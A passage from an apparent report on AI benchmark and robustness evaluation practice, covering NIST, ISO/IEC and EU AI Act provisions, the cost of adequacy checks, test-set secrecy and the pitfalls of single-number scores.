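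The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published NIST AI 800-2, which gives guidance on running automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft, open for comment until 31 March 2026, that should make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. The guidance covers how evaluators run a test and doesn't grade particular tests or models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

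A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, comes closer to covering both parts. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks with a statistical method that separates the sources of variation in the scores. The method estimates each model's accuracy, the uncertainty in that estimate, and the difficulty of the items, so one set of runs yields information about both the models and the test. Like item response theory, it can't show that an attack has missed many more failures in one model than in another.

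The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). An evaluator could follow it carefully and still not know whether a low failure rate means that a model is robust.

International standards address test-set adequacy and model robustness in separate documents. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report from 2020, gives guidelines for testing systems that contain AI, including coverage measures for neural networks, so it mostly concerns the test. The ISO/IEC 24029 series concerns the robustness of the network itself. Wang and colleagues describe part 1, a technical report from 2021, as a set of methods and processes for evaluating that robustness. Part 2, which became a full standard in 2023, covers formal methods, which can supply certificates.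 The draft of part 2 also defines a network's domain as the set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. Evaluators can turn those attributes into a list of conditions for the coverage field.

Technical reports give guidance and set no requirements. Even a full standard binds a company only if a contract or law requires it, or if the company decides to adopt it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. This requirement applies to the system rather than the test, although the Act also requires technical documentation that describes the testing procedures and the metrics for robustness. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but there is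 no pass mark and no rule for deciding when a test is adequate. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems apply in later stages.

### Cost, incentives, secrecy and the wish for one number

A two-part report takes more time and money than a single score. METR says that evaluating one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, with about 1,000 runs and several people checking suspicious ones. The twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs on one model, covering six effort settings under each of two harnesses, cost about $359,000. Repeating a known-fault check for every model adds to the work and expense, and small teams may not be able to afford it.

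But evaluators need to report only the fields that their claim requires. To show that a model can fail, they need one confirmed failure and no reference models. Ranking F and G in the example took 200 planted failures per model, compared with 1,000 ordinary items, so the check might add about a fifth to the work of running the attacks, plus the work of modifying the networks. Teams without the resources for this check can still publish their scores as upper limits and leave out the ranking.

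A suite's developers may also start optimizing for adequacy scores. They could plant failures that any attack would find, or count five densities of fog as five weather conditions. It helps if an outsider plants the failures after the developers have finalized the attack, and if the developers publish how many of the same failures random search finds. These precautions won't stop every trick, and adequacy scores will probably become less informative once companies compete on them.

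Publishing the details of a test can help developers train on it. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and ARC Prize's headline scores come from a "semi-private" set. Evaluators can do the same and still publish the number of items of each type, the results of the validity checks and a version number. Outsiders can't check private items for wrong labels, so somebody independent needs access to them. Evaluators can also run models on both public and private items of similar difficulty. If one model scores 80% on the public items and 60% on the private ones while other models score about the same on both, it has probably benefited from exposure to the public set. Keeping the items secret won't stop developers from preparing for a well-known attack, since they can run the attack on their own pictures.

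Users often want a single number because it helps them choose between products, but such a number can easily mislead, as it did with METR's time horizons. METR explains on its page that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, yet Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, notes that people often misinterpreted the original plot. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so it doesn't predict the result on a given task.

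A suite can still publish a single number if it also shows how much the result depends on how the scores are combined. For F and G, that number could be an average of the two Test 2 scores, weighted by how often a buyer expects each type of change. Equal weights give F 42% and G 61%. G stays ahead as long as pixel changes make up more than about 7% of the cases, so most buyers could rely on the ranking without knowing their exact mix. The same calculation on Test 1 puts F ahead for every mix, which is why a suite should withhold the single number when a test fails its known-fault check.
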